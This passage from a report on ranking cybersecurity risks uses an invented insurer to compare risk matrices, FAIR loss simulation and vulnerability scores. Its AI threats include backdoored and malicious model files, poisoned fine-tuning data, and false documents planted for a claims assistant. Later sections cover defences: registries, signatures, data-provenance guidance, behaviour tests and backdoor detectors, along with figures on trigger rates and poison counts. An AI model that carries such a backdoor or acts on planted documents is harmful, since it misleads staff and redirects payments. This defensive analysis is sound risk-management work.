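| Criminal who publishes a backdoored model | An engineer downloads it for use as a coding agent | Source code and cloud accounts | Investigation, recovery and stolen data |
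| Ransomware gang | An unpatched remote-access server | The claims system | Interrupted business and recovery |

For the first column, teams can take prompts from the attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge in NIST's draft attack taxonomy.

Every scenario should cover the same period, count the same kinds of loss and assume the controls the company has today. If the team assumes working backups when it estimates losses from ransomware, but assumes nobody checks payments when it estimates losses from the false bank details, the AI threat will look worse than it is.

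Splitting a scenario makes sense when its parts would have different frequencies, losses or controls. The team also has to decide where to count events that fit two rows. For example, the fraudster's stolen login could go under stolen credentials, so the team should count the loss in one row and note it in the other.

### The likelihood and impact matrix

To use a matrix, a team picks a likelihood band and an impact band for each risk, then reads the rating from the cell where they meet. This takes minutes and requires no data, which is why matrices are so common.

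The best-known criticism is Tony Cox's 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* As Julian Talbot (2018) summarises it, Cox argues that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

As an invented example, suppose a matrix divides likelihood at a 50% chance per year and impact at $500,000. A risk below both thresholds is "low", and a risk above only one is "medium".

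| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False bank details | 60% | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| Ransomware | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| Backdoored model | 10% | $650,000 | Medium | $65,000 |

Ransomware has the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. A coin toss would put it above each of the others half the time, but this matrix never does, because the likelier risks in the table cause smaller losses, a pattern called negative correlation. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random ranking can do better than a matrix in this situation. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox as writing that matrices can be "very useful" when likelihood and impact rise together, but that negative correlation may be common in practice. It is probably common in cybersecurity, where fraudulent emails arrive every day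 and disasters are rare.

Frequent small losses are easy to underrate. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. A leak of one ounce five times an hour is rated medium, although it loses 52.5 pounds a week, while a leak of 10 pounds once a week is rated high. Data poisoning could cause similar losses. If an insurer's poisoned model added $20 to each of 50,000 claims a year, the insurer would lose $1 million a year, though each error would look trivial.

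Many teams number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Krisper objects that these numbers only show an order, so their product has no clear meaning. The choice of numbers can even reverse a ranking. Take a backdoor in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band, and a fraud in the second-lowest likelihood band and the middle impact band:

Bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5: backdoor 1 × 5 = 5, fraud 2 × 3 = 6

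Bands numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16: backdoor 1 × 16 = 16, fraud 2 × 4 = 8

Krisper lists both numberings among the options for such scales.

The lowest likelihood band causes the most problems when ranking AI threats. If it covers everything below 10% a year, a backdoor with a 5% chance gets the same rating as one with a 0.005% chance, even though the first is a thousand times more likely. Most of the uncertainty about poisoning and model injection falls within that band.

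Talbot defends matrices but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. A company that wants to keep its matrix can define the bands in dollars and events per year, add one or two more bands at the bottom, and calculate the expected loss whenever a decision depends on which of two risks is larger.

### Loss estimation with ranges

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a well-known method for estimating losses in money. It uses the same basic formula as the expected annual loss in this report, with different names:

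Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

Annual loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

Threat event frequency is the number of attempts per year, and vulnerability is the chance that one succeeds. Loss magnitude includes direct costs and later ones, such as fines and lost customers.

For each input, the team gives a range that it is 90% sure contains the true value. A computer then simulates many possible years:

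1. It draws a frequency from the range and uses it to draw a number of losses for the year.
2. It draws a size for each loss and adds them up.
3. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the yearly totals.

This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. Its main output is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. The curve distinguishes risks with the same average annual loss, such as the two $200,000 risks in the first section. The one with $500,000 losses has almost no chance of costing more than $5 million in a year, while the one with a $20 million loss has a 1% chance.

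Krisper prefers this approach to matrices because it keeps the units and the uncertainty, but acknowledges that it doesn't correct for missing factors. For example, a team that forgets a backdoor needs a trigger will overestimate the risk, however many years it simulates.

FAIR also needs some adjustment for AI threats. It normally derives vulnerability by comparing the attacker's capability with the strength of the defences. A planted document's success depends less on that comparison than on whether the search selects it, whether the model relies on it and whether anyone checks the result. Estimating the probability of each stage separately and multiplying the estimates works better, as in the earlier example of the false bank notice. The simulation must also allow for shared causes. If the insurer builds three systems on one backdoored model, all three may fail in the same year.

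A less obvious problem is that very wide ranges inflate the expected loss. Suppose the team is 90% sure that it faces between 0.1 and 10 attempts a year, and uses a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary by factors of ten. The median is 1 attempt, but the high values pull the average up to 2.7. If the team is less sure and widens the range to 0.01 to 100, the median is still 1 but the average rises to about 50. The expected loss grows almost twentyfold without any new evidence of attacks. The team should report the median beside the average, and ask whether anyone believes the top of the range.

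### Scores for software flaws

Security teams already use several methods to decide which software flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker could reach it and what they would gain. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers anywhere will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. The team answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, and gets an action, such as fixing it immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. The four criteria in CISA's June directive work similarly.

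These methods suit the part of model injection that depends on ordinary software flaws, such as the PyTorch flaw that let a malicious model file run code despite the loading restriction. That flaw had a known cause and a fix. But a false bank notice in a shared folder has no CVE number, so EPSS can't score it, and installing an update won't remove it.

None of the scores measures a company's loss. The NIST report *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and Its Applicability to Federal Agency Systems*, which covers an old version of CVSS, lists separate "environmental" metrics for factors such as collateral damage. Each organisation has to fill these in itself. Even then, multiplying a score of 9 out of 10 by the number of attempted attacks doesn't give a loss in dollars.

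OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. The current draft dates from March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The draft covers ten risks, including manipulation of an agent's memory and attacks through its supply chain, which come closest to data poisoning and model injection. AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score for features of the agent that could amplify the harm. The security company Spektion lists several of these features, including unpredictable behaviour, memory that lasts between sessions and an agent's ability to change its own code.

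AIVSS could help the insurer decide which of two agents to secure first. It is less useful for planted documents, since the team would have to make up a CVSS score for something that isn't a software flaw. It also doesn't estimate how often attacks happen, so it can't show whether either agent matters more than the unpatched server.

### Priority ratings in NIST's draft profile

The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues rates security activities instead of threats. It gives each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework three ratings, one for securing AI systems ("Secure"), one for using AI in defence ("Defend") and one for resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). A 1 means high priority, a 2 means moderate and a 3 means "foundational", which the draft says is not the same as low. The drafters call the exercise subjective.

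The table shows the "Secure" ratings that bear most directly on the supply of data and models.

| Outcome | Identifier | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk is part of wider risk management | GV.SC-03 | 1 |
| The organisation records and monitors supplier risks | GV.SC-07 | 1 |
| It keeps an inventory of data and metadata | ID.AM-07 | 1 |
| It manages systems and data throughout their life cycles | ID.AM-08 | 1 |
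| It records the likelihood and impact of threats | ID.RA-04 | 1 |
| It protects stored data | PR.DS-01 | 1 |
| It has a supply chain risk programme | GV.SC-01 | 2 |
| It checks hardware and software before use | ID.RA-09 | 2 |
| It prevents unauthorised software from running | PR.PS-05 | 2 |
| It keeps tested backups | PR.DS-11 | 2 |
| It uses threat estimates to set priorities | ID.RA-05 | 3 |

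The draft's explanations are more useful than its numbers. Under GV.SC-01, for example, the draft advises organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. Under PR.DS-11, it recommends backing up validated models and clean training datasets so that a company can recover from poisoning.

The insurer can't use the ratings to decide whether to make a data inventory before it patches the remote-access server, because they contain no frequencies or losses. The ratings can also conflict. Preventing unauthorised software gets a 2 under "Secure" but a 1 under "Thwart", and a company has only one budget for it.

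NIST may drop the ratings altogether. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). On 28 April it presented four options, according to the slides for its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026): keep the three levels, add a fourth, rate how far AI changes each activity, or remove the priorities. It preferred to remove the priorities and keep the explanations, partly because the priorities might go out of date quickly.

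NIST had planned to release the next draft in 2026. In mid-November the project's web page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". A company can use the explanations as a checklist but shouldn't base a scoring system on the numbers.

### Estimating a frequency with almost no recorded cases

Loss estimation needs a number of attempts per year, which nobody has counted for most attacks on AI. A team can still narrow the possibilities by breaking the number into parts that it knows something about. Suppose 40 contractors can edit the insurer's shared folder, each has a 2% chance of losing a login to a thief in a year, and 5% of thieves would use it to plant a false document:

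40 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.04 attempts a year, or one in 25 years

The contractor count is known, and the 2% could come from the company's own records. The 5% is a guess, so it needs the widest range, perhaps 0.5% to 30%.

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but they can improve with practice. In calibration training, each person gives 90% ranges for perhaps 20 questions with known answers, such as how many days the last urgent update took to install. About 18 of the ranges should contain the answer. Someone who gets only 11 right needs to widen their ranges. Krisper notes that Douglas Hubbard, who writes on measuring risk, recommends regular and immediate feedback. Estimators should also write down their ranges before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone's answer. This training helps people judge how unsure they are, but it doesn't give them facts about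 the threats themselves, such as how often criminals publish backdoored models.

Comparable attacks on ordinary software can provide a starting point. In the previous section, the insurer estimated a 3.4% chance per year of a breach that involves a third party. Suppose it installs 100 outside software components a year, two of which are models. If a model were as likely as any other component to be the way in, the estimate would be

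3.4% × 2 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.07% a year

This figure is rough. It is too high because many third-party breaches have nothing to do with tampered software, but companies may also inspect models less carefully than other software, which would make it too low. A range from a tenth of the figure to ten times the figure, or 0.007% to 0.7%, seems reasonable. Even the top of that range is far below the roughly 10% that a team might estimate after reading about a successful laboratory attack.

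The team should then update its estimate as evidence comes in. A simple formula from Bayesian statistics treats the initial estimate as if it came from earlier observations:

New estimate = (prior attacks + attacks found) ÷ (prior years + years watched × share of attacks the checks would catch)

Suppose the team starts with an estimate of one planted document every two years, which it treats as one attack observed in two years. It then watches its logs for a year, where it would detect half of such attacks.

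No attacks found: (1 + 0) ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.4 a year

One attack found: (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 a year

If the checks would catch only 1% of attacks, as might be true of backdoors in model weights, a year without a discovery would lower the estimate by half a percent.

Even with perfect logs, security teams need a long time to rule out rare attacks. If attacks happened once a year on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. If they happened once every ten years, the chance would be 74%. Three years without an attack are therefore good evidence against yearly attacks, but weak evidence against rarer ones.

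### Separate AI list or shared register

Some organisations keep AI risks on their own list. One argument for this is that AI systems, according to Megas and colleagues, are less predictable than other software and need different methods for calculating risk. AI specialists can also update a short list of their own whenever a new attack appears, without waiting for the company's quarterly review. In a shared register, a threat with a wide range of risk estimates and no recorded victims may always rank below ransomware, which has thousands of victims.

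A separate list of AI threats makes its top item look urgent even if that item would rank twentieth across the whole company. Nobody can tell from the list whether to spend the next $50,000 on scanning models or on patching servers. The two lists may also count the same loss twice, as could easily happen with AI-written phishing. The same draft profile advises organisations to bring AI risk into their existing risk management, in line with Witte's enterprise-wide approach.

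The case for one register is stronger, because the money comes from one budget. The specialists' objections are mostly about how to produce the estimates, and a shared register can accommodate them. The specialists can keep separate working notes on each AI system, including the model version and test results, and enter only the scenarios, ranges and owners in the register. A label on each AI row lets them pull out their own list. The register should also show the range beside the average, so that managers can see which threats rank low for lack of evidence.

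### Methods for organisations of different sizes

| Organisation | For ranking scenarios | For software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with no security staff | A matrix with bands in dollars and events per year, for five to ten scenarios | Automatic updates, and prompt action on flaws that attackers are known to use |
| Medium, with a small security team | Low, middle and high loss estimates in a spreadsheet, for about a dozen scenarios | CVSS and EPSS, adjusted for which systems face the internet |
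| Large, with risk analysts | Simulation for the largest scenarios, with trained estimators | SSVC or a similar decision tree; AIVSS for comparing agents |

The right ranking method may depend more on what a company's AI can do than on the company's size. A firm with ten employees and an AI agent that pays invoices should estimate the possible losses from that agent in dollars, even if it uses a risk matrix for everything else. A large company doesn't have to simulate every scenario. If the lowest plausible loss from ransomware is greater than the highest plausible loss from a poisoned manual, ransomware ranks higher without a simulation, and the analysts' time is better spent on scenarios whose loss ranges overlap.

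## A worked ranking for one company

Suppose the insurer has 1,200 staff and annual revenue of $600 million. Its security team has written seven scenarios and agreed on one number for each input. All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Threat | Attempts per year | Chance that one succeeds | Loss if it does | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password that leads to ransomware | 20 | 0.5% | $4 million | $400,000 |
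| Break-in through an unpatched server | 10 | 0.8% | $3 million | $240,000 |
| Malicious model file | 4 | 1.5% | $2 million | $120,000 |
| Payment fraud with a cloned voice | 30 | 1% | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| Poisoned document in the claims assistant | 12 | 2% | $150,000 | $36,000 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 0.2 | 10% | $1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Backdoor in a hosted model | 0.01 | 10% | $5 million | $5,000 |

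The team sorts break-ins by how the attacker gets in, so ransomware that arrives through an unpatched server belongs in the second row. It counts only serious attempts, such as those by a criminal with a working password, and excludes random password guessing.

Attacks on the insurer's own AI account for $191,000 of the $891,000 total, or about a fifth. The order would be very different if the team ranked threats by how often they succeed. Two-thirds of the 0.8 successful attacks expected each year would be voice frauds or poisoned documents, which together cause only 11% of the expected loss.

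### Comparing the inputs with published figures

The insurer has probably overestimated how often attackers break in. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on more than 150,000 incidents, estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one incident in a year, and a financial firm 6.8%. Cyentia chose a method that gives high estimates, but its data leave out incidents that never became public.

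Insurance claims suggest a similar rate. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* covers 2025 claims at Coalition, a cyber insurer. Business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account, made up 31% of claims and had a frequency of 0.47%, which implies an overall claim frequency of about 1.5%. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue claimed five times as often as smaller ones (Coalition, 2026), so their rate was roughly 7%.

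The first two rows of the example imply 0.18 successful break-ins a year, or a one-in-six chance of at least one. That is more than double either published rate, even though the published rates cover every kind of incident. But the team shouldn't correct only the rows that have published data. If it divided only those two rows by 2.5, the malicious model file would move up to second place just because nobody has published a rate for it.

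The team can also get data on losses from Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which covers about 38,000 paid insurance claims in the United States, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Threat | Loss in the example | Closest published losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $4 million | Cyentia Institute: median $3.2 million, with one in ten above $27.6 million; Coalition: average $269,000 |
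| Unpatched server | $3 million | Cyentia Institute, all system intrusions: median $1.3 million, with one in ten above $7.4 million |
| Malicious model file | $2 million | Verizon, all software supply chain claims: median $252,666, with the top 2.5% above $100 million |
| Voice-clone fraud | $200,000 | Business email compromise: FBI average about $123,000, Verizon median in the mid-$50,000s |
| Poisoned document | $150,000 | IBM, prompt injection: average $5.89 million |
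| Poisoned fine-tuning data | $1.5 million | None |
| Backdoor in a hosted model | $5 million | None |

The ransomware figures differ so much partly because they describe different companies and different costs. Coalition's average covers businesses of all sizes, and insurance claims leave out uninsured losses. Cyentia uses losses that became public, which tend to be large. IBM's average cost for a breach at a financial services company is $6.3 million, more than any loss in the example.

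The team also needs to enter the average loss in the formula, not the median. Across all of Cyentia's incidents from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the average was $14 million. The insurer's $4 million is close to the median for ransomware. If ransomware losses follow a lognormal distribution, Cyentia's two figures imply an average of about $13 million. The insurer may therefore have set the loss about three times too low and the frequency about two and a half times too high. Correcting both gives roughly $500,000 a year, so the original $400,000 is still a reasonable estimate because the two errors largely cancel out.

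The order of the top two rows is less certain. Verizon found 22 break-ins through exploited flaws for every 15 through stolen credentials in the insurer's sector. If the insurer's 0.18 break-ins a year were split in that ratio, the unpatched server would cost $321,000 and the stolen password $292,000, which reverses their order. Cyentia, however, finds that attackers use compromised accounts more often than flaws in public-facing applications, so the team should treat the two threats as tied.

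Using the FBI's average loss would reduce the voice fraud total from $60,000 to about $37,000, almost level with the poisoned document. The number of attempts is harder to check because none of these sources counts voice cloning separately. PPC Land reports that business email compromise complaints mentioning AI involved $30.3 million in losses, about 1% of the FBI's total for that crime. The FBI applies the AI label only when victims mention AI, and someone fooled by a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned.

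IBM's average for prompt injection is 39 times the insurer's $150,000 figure for a poisoned document. The insurer chose that amount because its assistant only answers questions, and a false bank account for a repair firm that earns $40,000 a month might go unnoticed for nearly four months. If the same document could make the assistant leak the claims folder, the loss might be much closer to IBM's average, and the team should enter that as a separate scenario.

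Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) lists data poisoning, which includes poisoned fine-tuning data, among the most expensive attacks on AI but doesn't say how much it costs.

### Two inputs that could change the ranking

Nobody knows how often someone tries to poison an insurer's fine-tuning data, so the team's estimate of 0.2 attempts a year could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate for malicious model files is also doubtful. Four attempts a year, each with a 1.5% chance of success, come to 6% a year, whereas the insurer's earlier comparison with other outside software gave about 0.07%, with 0.7% as the top of the range. A figure of 6% might be reasonable for an insurer whose engineers try unfamiliar models every week, but not for one that downloads two models a year.

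The table changes one input at a time and leaves the other six rows as they were.

| Input | Expected annual loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 attempts a year on fine-tuning data | $3,000 | 7th |
| 0.2 attempts a year (original) | $30,000 | 6th |
| 2 attempts a year | $300,000 | 2nd |
| 6% chance a year of a successful model-file attack (original) | $120,000 | 3rd |
| 0.7% chance a year | $14,000 | 6th |
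| 0.07% chance a year | $1,400 | 7th |

Poisoned fine-tuning data could therefore be the least important threat on the list or the second most important. A range this wide also raises the average. If the team is 90% sure that the number of attempts lies between 0.02 and 2, and models it with a lognormal distribution, the average is 0.53. That gives an expected loss of about $80,000 and ranks the threat fourth.

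The team doesn't need the exact number of attempts to decide whether to act. Suppose that checks on the fine-tuning data would cost $20,000 a year and halve the expected loss. Each attempt carries an expected loss of 10% × $1.5 million = $150,000, so the checks pay for themselves if

attempts per year > $20,000 ÷ (0.5 × $150,000) ≈ 0.27

That is about one attempt every four years. The team can now ask whether attempts are more or less frequent, which is easier than choosing a number from a hundredfold range. For example, it could search last year's training records for claimants who contributed unusually many letters. Finding even one serious attempt would be a strong reason to pay for the checks.

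Other rankings are much more stable. The hosted-model backdoor would have to be more than six times as likely, or as costly, to overtake even the original estimate for fine-tuning data. More research into the backdoor's likelihood would probably not change what the insurer does this year.

### Letting the assistant make payments

The claims assistant answers questions, and staff make the payments. Suppose the insurer now lets it pay repair firms directly. A planted document that once misled a clerk about one firm could redirect a whole month's payments to 50 firms, at $40,000 each:

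50 × $40,000 = $2 million

12 × 2% × $2 million = $480,000 a year

The poisoned document moves from fifth place to first, above ransomware, though only the assistant's permissions have changed.

Even $480,000 may be too low. If the original 2% allowed for clerks catching some of the false notices, the team should also raise its estimate of the attack's chance of success.

Limits on the permission reduce the loss in proportion. If the assistant had to stop for human approval after paying out $250,000, the most that one document could cost before someone looked would be $250,000:

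12 × 2% × $250,000 = $60,000 a year

This assumes that the person approving the next payment would notice the fraud.

Unlimited payments add $444,000 a year to the expected loss. If an accounts clerk costs $70,000 a year, another invented figure, the assistant would have to replace more than six clerks to cover that. With the limit, the increase is $24,000, and the assistant could be worthwhile if it saved slightly more than a third of one clerk's time. The manager who wants the feature should see these figures before the insurer switches it on.

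### Ranking by saving per dollar

The expected annual loss shows which threats cost the most, but the insurer also needs to know where spending would help most. For each possible measure, the team estimates the yearly cost and the share of the expected loss it would remove. These estimates are also invented, and they assume the original assistant, which can't make payments.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in expected loss | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar |
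|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-file checks | $30,000 | 70% of $120,000 | $84,000 | 2.8 |
| Document controls | $12,000 | 50% of $36,000 | $18,000 | 1.5 |
| Login and backup work | $200,000 | 50% of $400,000 | $200,000 | 1.0 |
| Faster patching | $150,000 | 50% of $240,000 | $120,000 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuning data checks | $20,000 | 50% of $30,000 | $15,000 | 0.75 |

Ransomware causes the largest expected loss, but the measure against it ranks third. It would save more than twice as much as the model-file checks but cost nearly seven times as much. Document controls rank second because they are cheap, even though the poisoned document is only fifth by expected loss. If the assistant could make unlimited payments, the same $12,000 would save $240,000, or $20 for every dollar spent.

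Model-file checks rank first because of a doubtful estimate that the chance of a successful attack is 6% a year. They cover their cost only if that chance is above about 2.1%. At 0.7%, they would save 33 cents per dollar spent and rank last. An insurer that rarely downloads models should find cheaper checks, or download from fewer publishers, before spending $30,000.

The ratio below 1 for patching applies only to the $150,000 for faster patching, so it isn't a reason for the insurer to stop installing updates. The 0.8% chance of success already assumes the updates that staff install today, and it would rise sharply if they stopped.

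Because the team can't buy part of a measure, buying from the top of the table down may not save the most. With a budget of $230,000, the team could work down the list, skip the login work because too little money is left for it, and buy the other four measures for $212,000, which would save $237,000. But model-file checks and login work together cost exactly $230,000 and would save $284,000. With so few measures, the team can compare every affordable combination in a spreadsheet.

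Measures can also overlap. Better login security would stop some attackers from using a contractor's stolen password to plant a document, so part of its benefit belongs in the poisoned-document row. If the insurer also bought document controls, those controls would have fewer attacks left to stop. The team should recalculate the remaining losses after each purchase instead of adding up the savings in the table.

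### When a ruinous loss comes first

Both rankings use average losses, so they give no extra weight to a loss that could close the insurer.

Published figures for the worst losses differ widely. Cyentia finds that the largest 5% of losses exceed the victim's annual revenue, which would be more than $600 million for this insurer. In Verizon's insurance data, the largest 2.5% of losses at companies with more than $25 million in revenue start at no more than 2% of revenue, or $12 million for this insurer. Cyentia's figure is probably too high for a company of this size, because small firms have larger losses relative to revenue. Verizon's is probably too low, because it leaves out uninsured losses and some claims reached the policy limit.

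Senior management can deal with this by setting a limit before anyone looks at the rankings. Suppose it decides that the insurer could not survive a loss of $100 million, and that no single threat may carry more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of one in any year. With Cyentia's figures and the same lognormal assumption, about 2% of ransomware losses would exceed $100 million:

0.1 successful attacks a year × 2% = 0.2%, or 1 in 500

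Ransomware is over the limit, so the login and backup work should come first even though it ranks third by savings per dollar. Halving the number of successful attacks would bring the chance down to about 1 in 1,000.

The rule doesn't apply to the hosted-model backdoor, which falls well within the limit. The team expects one successful attack in 1,000 years, with an average loss of $5 million. With that average, at most 5% of successful attacks could cost $100 million or more, so the chance of such a loss is at most 1 in 20,000 a year. The team's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 20 before the rule applied.

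Poisoned fine-tuning data could put the insurer over the limit if it used the fine-tuned model to set prices. Premiums set 5% too low on $600 million of business would cost it $30 million a year, and if nobody noticed, the total loss would pass $100 million in the fourth year. The team expects 0.02 successful poisonings a year. If one in ten led to a loss this large, the chance would be 0.2% a year, again over the limit. The insurer could remove most of that risk by having an actuary approve every price change, regardless of the return per dollar on the data checks.

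People can imagine a ruinous version of almost any attack, so the team should apply the rule only when it can describe each step from the attacker's first move to the loss and put a range on the likelihood. It should then choose the cheapest measure that brings the threat within the limit, and allocate the rest of the budget according to the saving per dollar.

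## Choosing controls and keeping the ranking current

The insurer's ranking matched each measure to one threat. But some measures reduce both old and new threats. A company should usually start with those, because they are worth having even if its estimates for AI attacks are wrong by a factor of ten.

### Controls that work against old and new threats

These controls remain relevant even as attacks get faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports on a CISA alert of 30 November about automated attack tools. According to CISA, the tools let attackers target more organisations and try more routes, but the techniques and the weaknesses they exploit stay the same.

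| Control | Use against established threats | Use against AI threats | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | A thief with a stolen account reaches fewer systems | A misled agent can do less damage | Harm within the remaining permissions, such as a wrong answer |
| Separated credentials | The password for the network doesn't open the backups | An agent can't edit the documents it relies on | An insider who holds both logins |
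| Logging | Staff can trace an intruder's steps | Staff can see which documents and memory notes the model received | A backdoor that has not yet acted |
| Tested backups | The company recovers from ransomware | The company returns to a clean document index, memory, dataset or model | Poison older than the oldest copy |

Limiting permissions is the control with the best evidence. In IBM's study, 92% of the companies that suffered an attack on AI lacked proper access controls, compared with about half of the others. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The second rule would forbid the insurer's payment agent. That rule is a sensible default, but a company can decide better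 if it has calculated its expected loss with a payment cap.

The low-skilled attacker in GAO's example got in with old stolen passwords because the devices didn't require a second login step. Separate credentials limit what such an attacker can do next, but only if staff promptly replace any that are stolen.

A useful log for an AI system records the model version, the user's request, the passages and memory notes the model received, and every tool it used. Without the passages, staff can't tell whether a bad answer came from a planted document or an ordinary mistake. Logs should go back more than a year, because some intruders stay hidden that long. The agent's own account should not be able to change the log.

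The age of a backup matters more for poisoning than for ransomware, because ransomware attackers reveal the attack when they demand payment. If someone plants a false notice on 1 March and the insurer finds it on 15 April, all of its last 30 daily copies contain the notice. The insurer can solve this cheaply by also keeping a few monthly copies. Staff can test a backup by restoring it on a spare machine and running their usual questions.

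### Rules for model files

The AI-specific controls appear here roughly in order of cost, though the order will differ for a company that already runs an internal software package repository. The first four make up the model-file checks in the insurer's ranking.

A list of approved publishers and file formats requires little work beyond writing it. It stops an engineer from downloading an imitation of a famous model or a pickle file from a stranger, but not a backdoored model from an approved publisher. The format rule also excludes many popular models that still use pickle. Nobody has published a good figure for how many malicious downloads such a list prevents.

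A company can enforce the list with an internal model registry, a store of approved files that records each one's source, version, hash, test results and owner. The company's systems load models only from the registry, so a publisher can't change a model without the company noticing, and staff can find every system that uses a model if someone reports tampering. A registry won't help with a file that was already bad when staff approved it, or with a model on a developer's laptop. A company needs the recorded hashes after an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

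A hash shows whether a file has changed, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash beside it. A digital signature protects against this because the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To pass off an altered file, the attacker would have to steal the private key or persuade the company to trust the wrong public key.

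A valid signature proves which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. The company that made PoisonGPT could have given it a valid signature.

Isolated loading means opening each new file on a machine with no internet connection, passwords or company data. Malicious code that runs there has nothing to steal, and staff may see it try to reach an outside address. Isolation doesn't depend on recognising the dangerous function, and scanners missed most of the dangerous functions that Liu and colleagues collected. Code that activates only on a real work computer can still get through, and a model with altered weights will load normally.

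### Rules for documents and training data

Access rules for a retrieval system determine who can add or edit documents and which documents each user's questions can reach. Earlier, the insurer estimated 0.04 attempts a year by thieves who use one of 40 contractors' logins to plant a document. If only ten contractors need to edit the folder, removing the other 30 cuts the estimate to

10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 attempts a year, or one in 100 years

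The insurer can also keep bank details in one database, require two people to approve any change to them, and have the assistant ignore bank details from anywhere else. These rules don't protect sources that outsiders must be able to write to, such as the claims mailbox. No experiment has measured the rules' effect on real companies, but a company can easily check the arithmetic against its own list of editors.

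The main official advice on training data comes from US, Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies, in guidance that ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's cyber security centre, published in May 2025. It recommends that organisations:

- sign each dataset when it arrives, and have anyone who later changes it sign the new version
- keep a ledger of changes that people can add to but not rewrite
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails
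- ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data.

These steps expose tampering after the data arrives and help staff trace it, but they don't detect data that was false from the start. A dishonest claimant's letter has a genuine sender and an accurate date, but the claim in it is invented. A supplier can also hold compromised data without knowing it, and honestly certify that it knows of none. The guidance doesn't include measurements of how well its controls work.

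Some of its advice looks weaker against backdoors than against general damage. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison if there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later found that a backdoor needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples even with much more clean data. Another recommendation is software that looks for unusual records, but the classifiers that Boisvert and colleagues tried caught at most 8% of directly poisoned traces.

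Reviewing what has changed since the last training run is more promising because it can limit how much one outsider contributes. In the retail test by Boisvert and colleagues, the attack needed about 100 poisoned samples to work reliably. If the insurer accepted at most ten letters per claimant, a fraudster would need ten identities to supply that many. Other attacks may need fewer samples, so the cap makes poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out.

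### Behaviour tests before release

Before releasing a new version of a model, the team tests it on a fixed set of questions and tasks and compares the results with the previous version's. This is probably the most expensive control, because staff have to write the tests, read the results and repeat the work for each version. ASD's ACSC says testing is necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model.

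If a model behaves properly in every one of n tests, the team can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3/n of similar inputs. With 300 tests, that is

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the tests, and a backdoor's trigger is chosen to be unlike them. Even a team that knew the trigger would need patience. The rare string in the study by Hu and colleagues worked on 1.8% of single tries in the largest model. For a 95% chance of seeing the attack at least once, a team would need

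ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.018) ≈ 165 tries

Each try should use a different prompt, because the successes came from a minority of prompts.

Tests are more useful if they resemble real work. The team should run an agent in the coding tool that staff use, since the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted were much less reliable in another tool. The team should also vary dates, customer names, languages and file paths, and check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Putting fake passwords on the test machine makes theft easier to spot.

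### Tests of backdoor detectors

Detectors promise to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Most do well on the backdoors their developers used and less well on others.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that scores a model's weights and flags the model if its score exceeds the highest score from a set of clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the study, but also two clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the original learning rate. Those two scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. A company that downloads a model rarely knows its learning rate, so it could not have recognised these false alarms. The researchers now recommend a corrected score.

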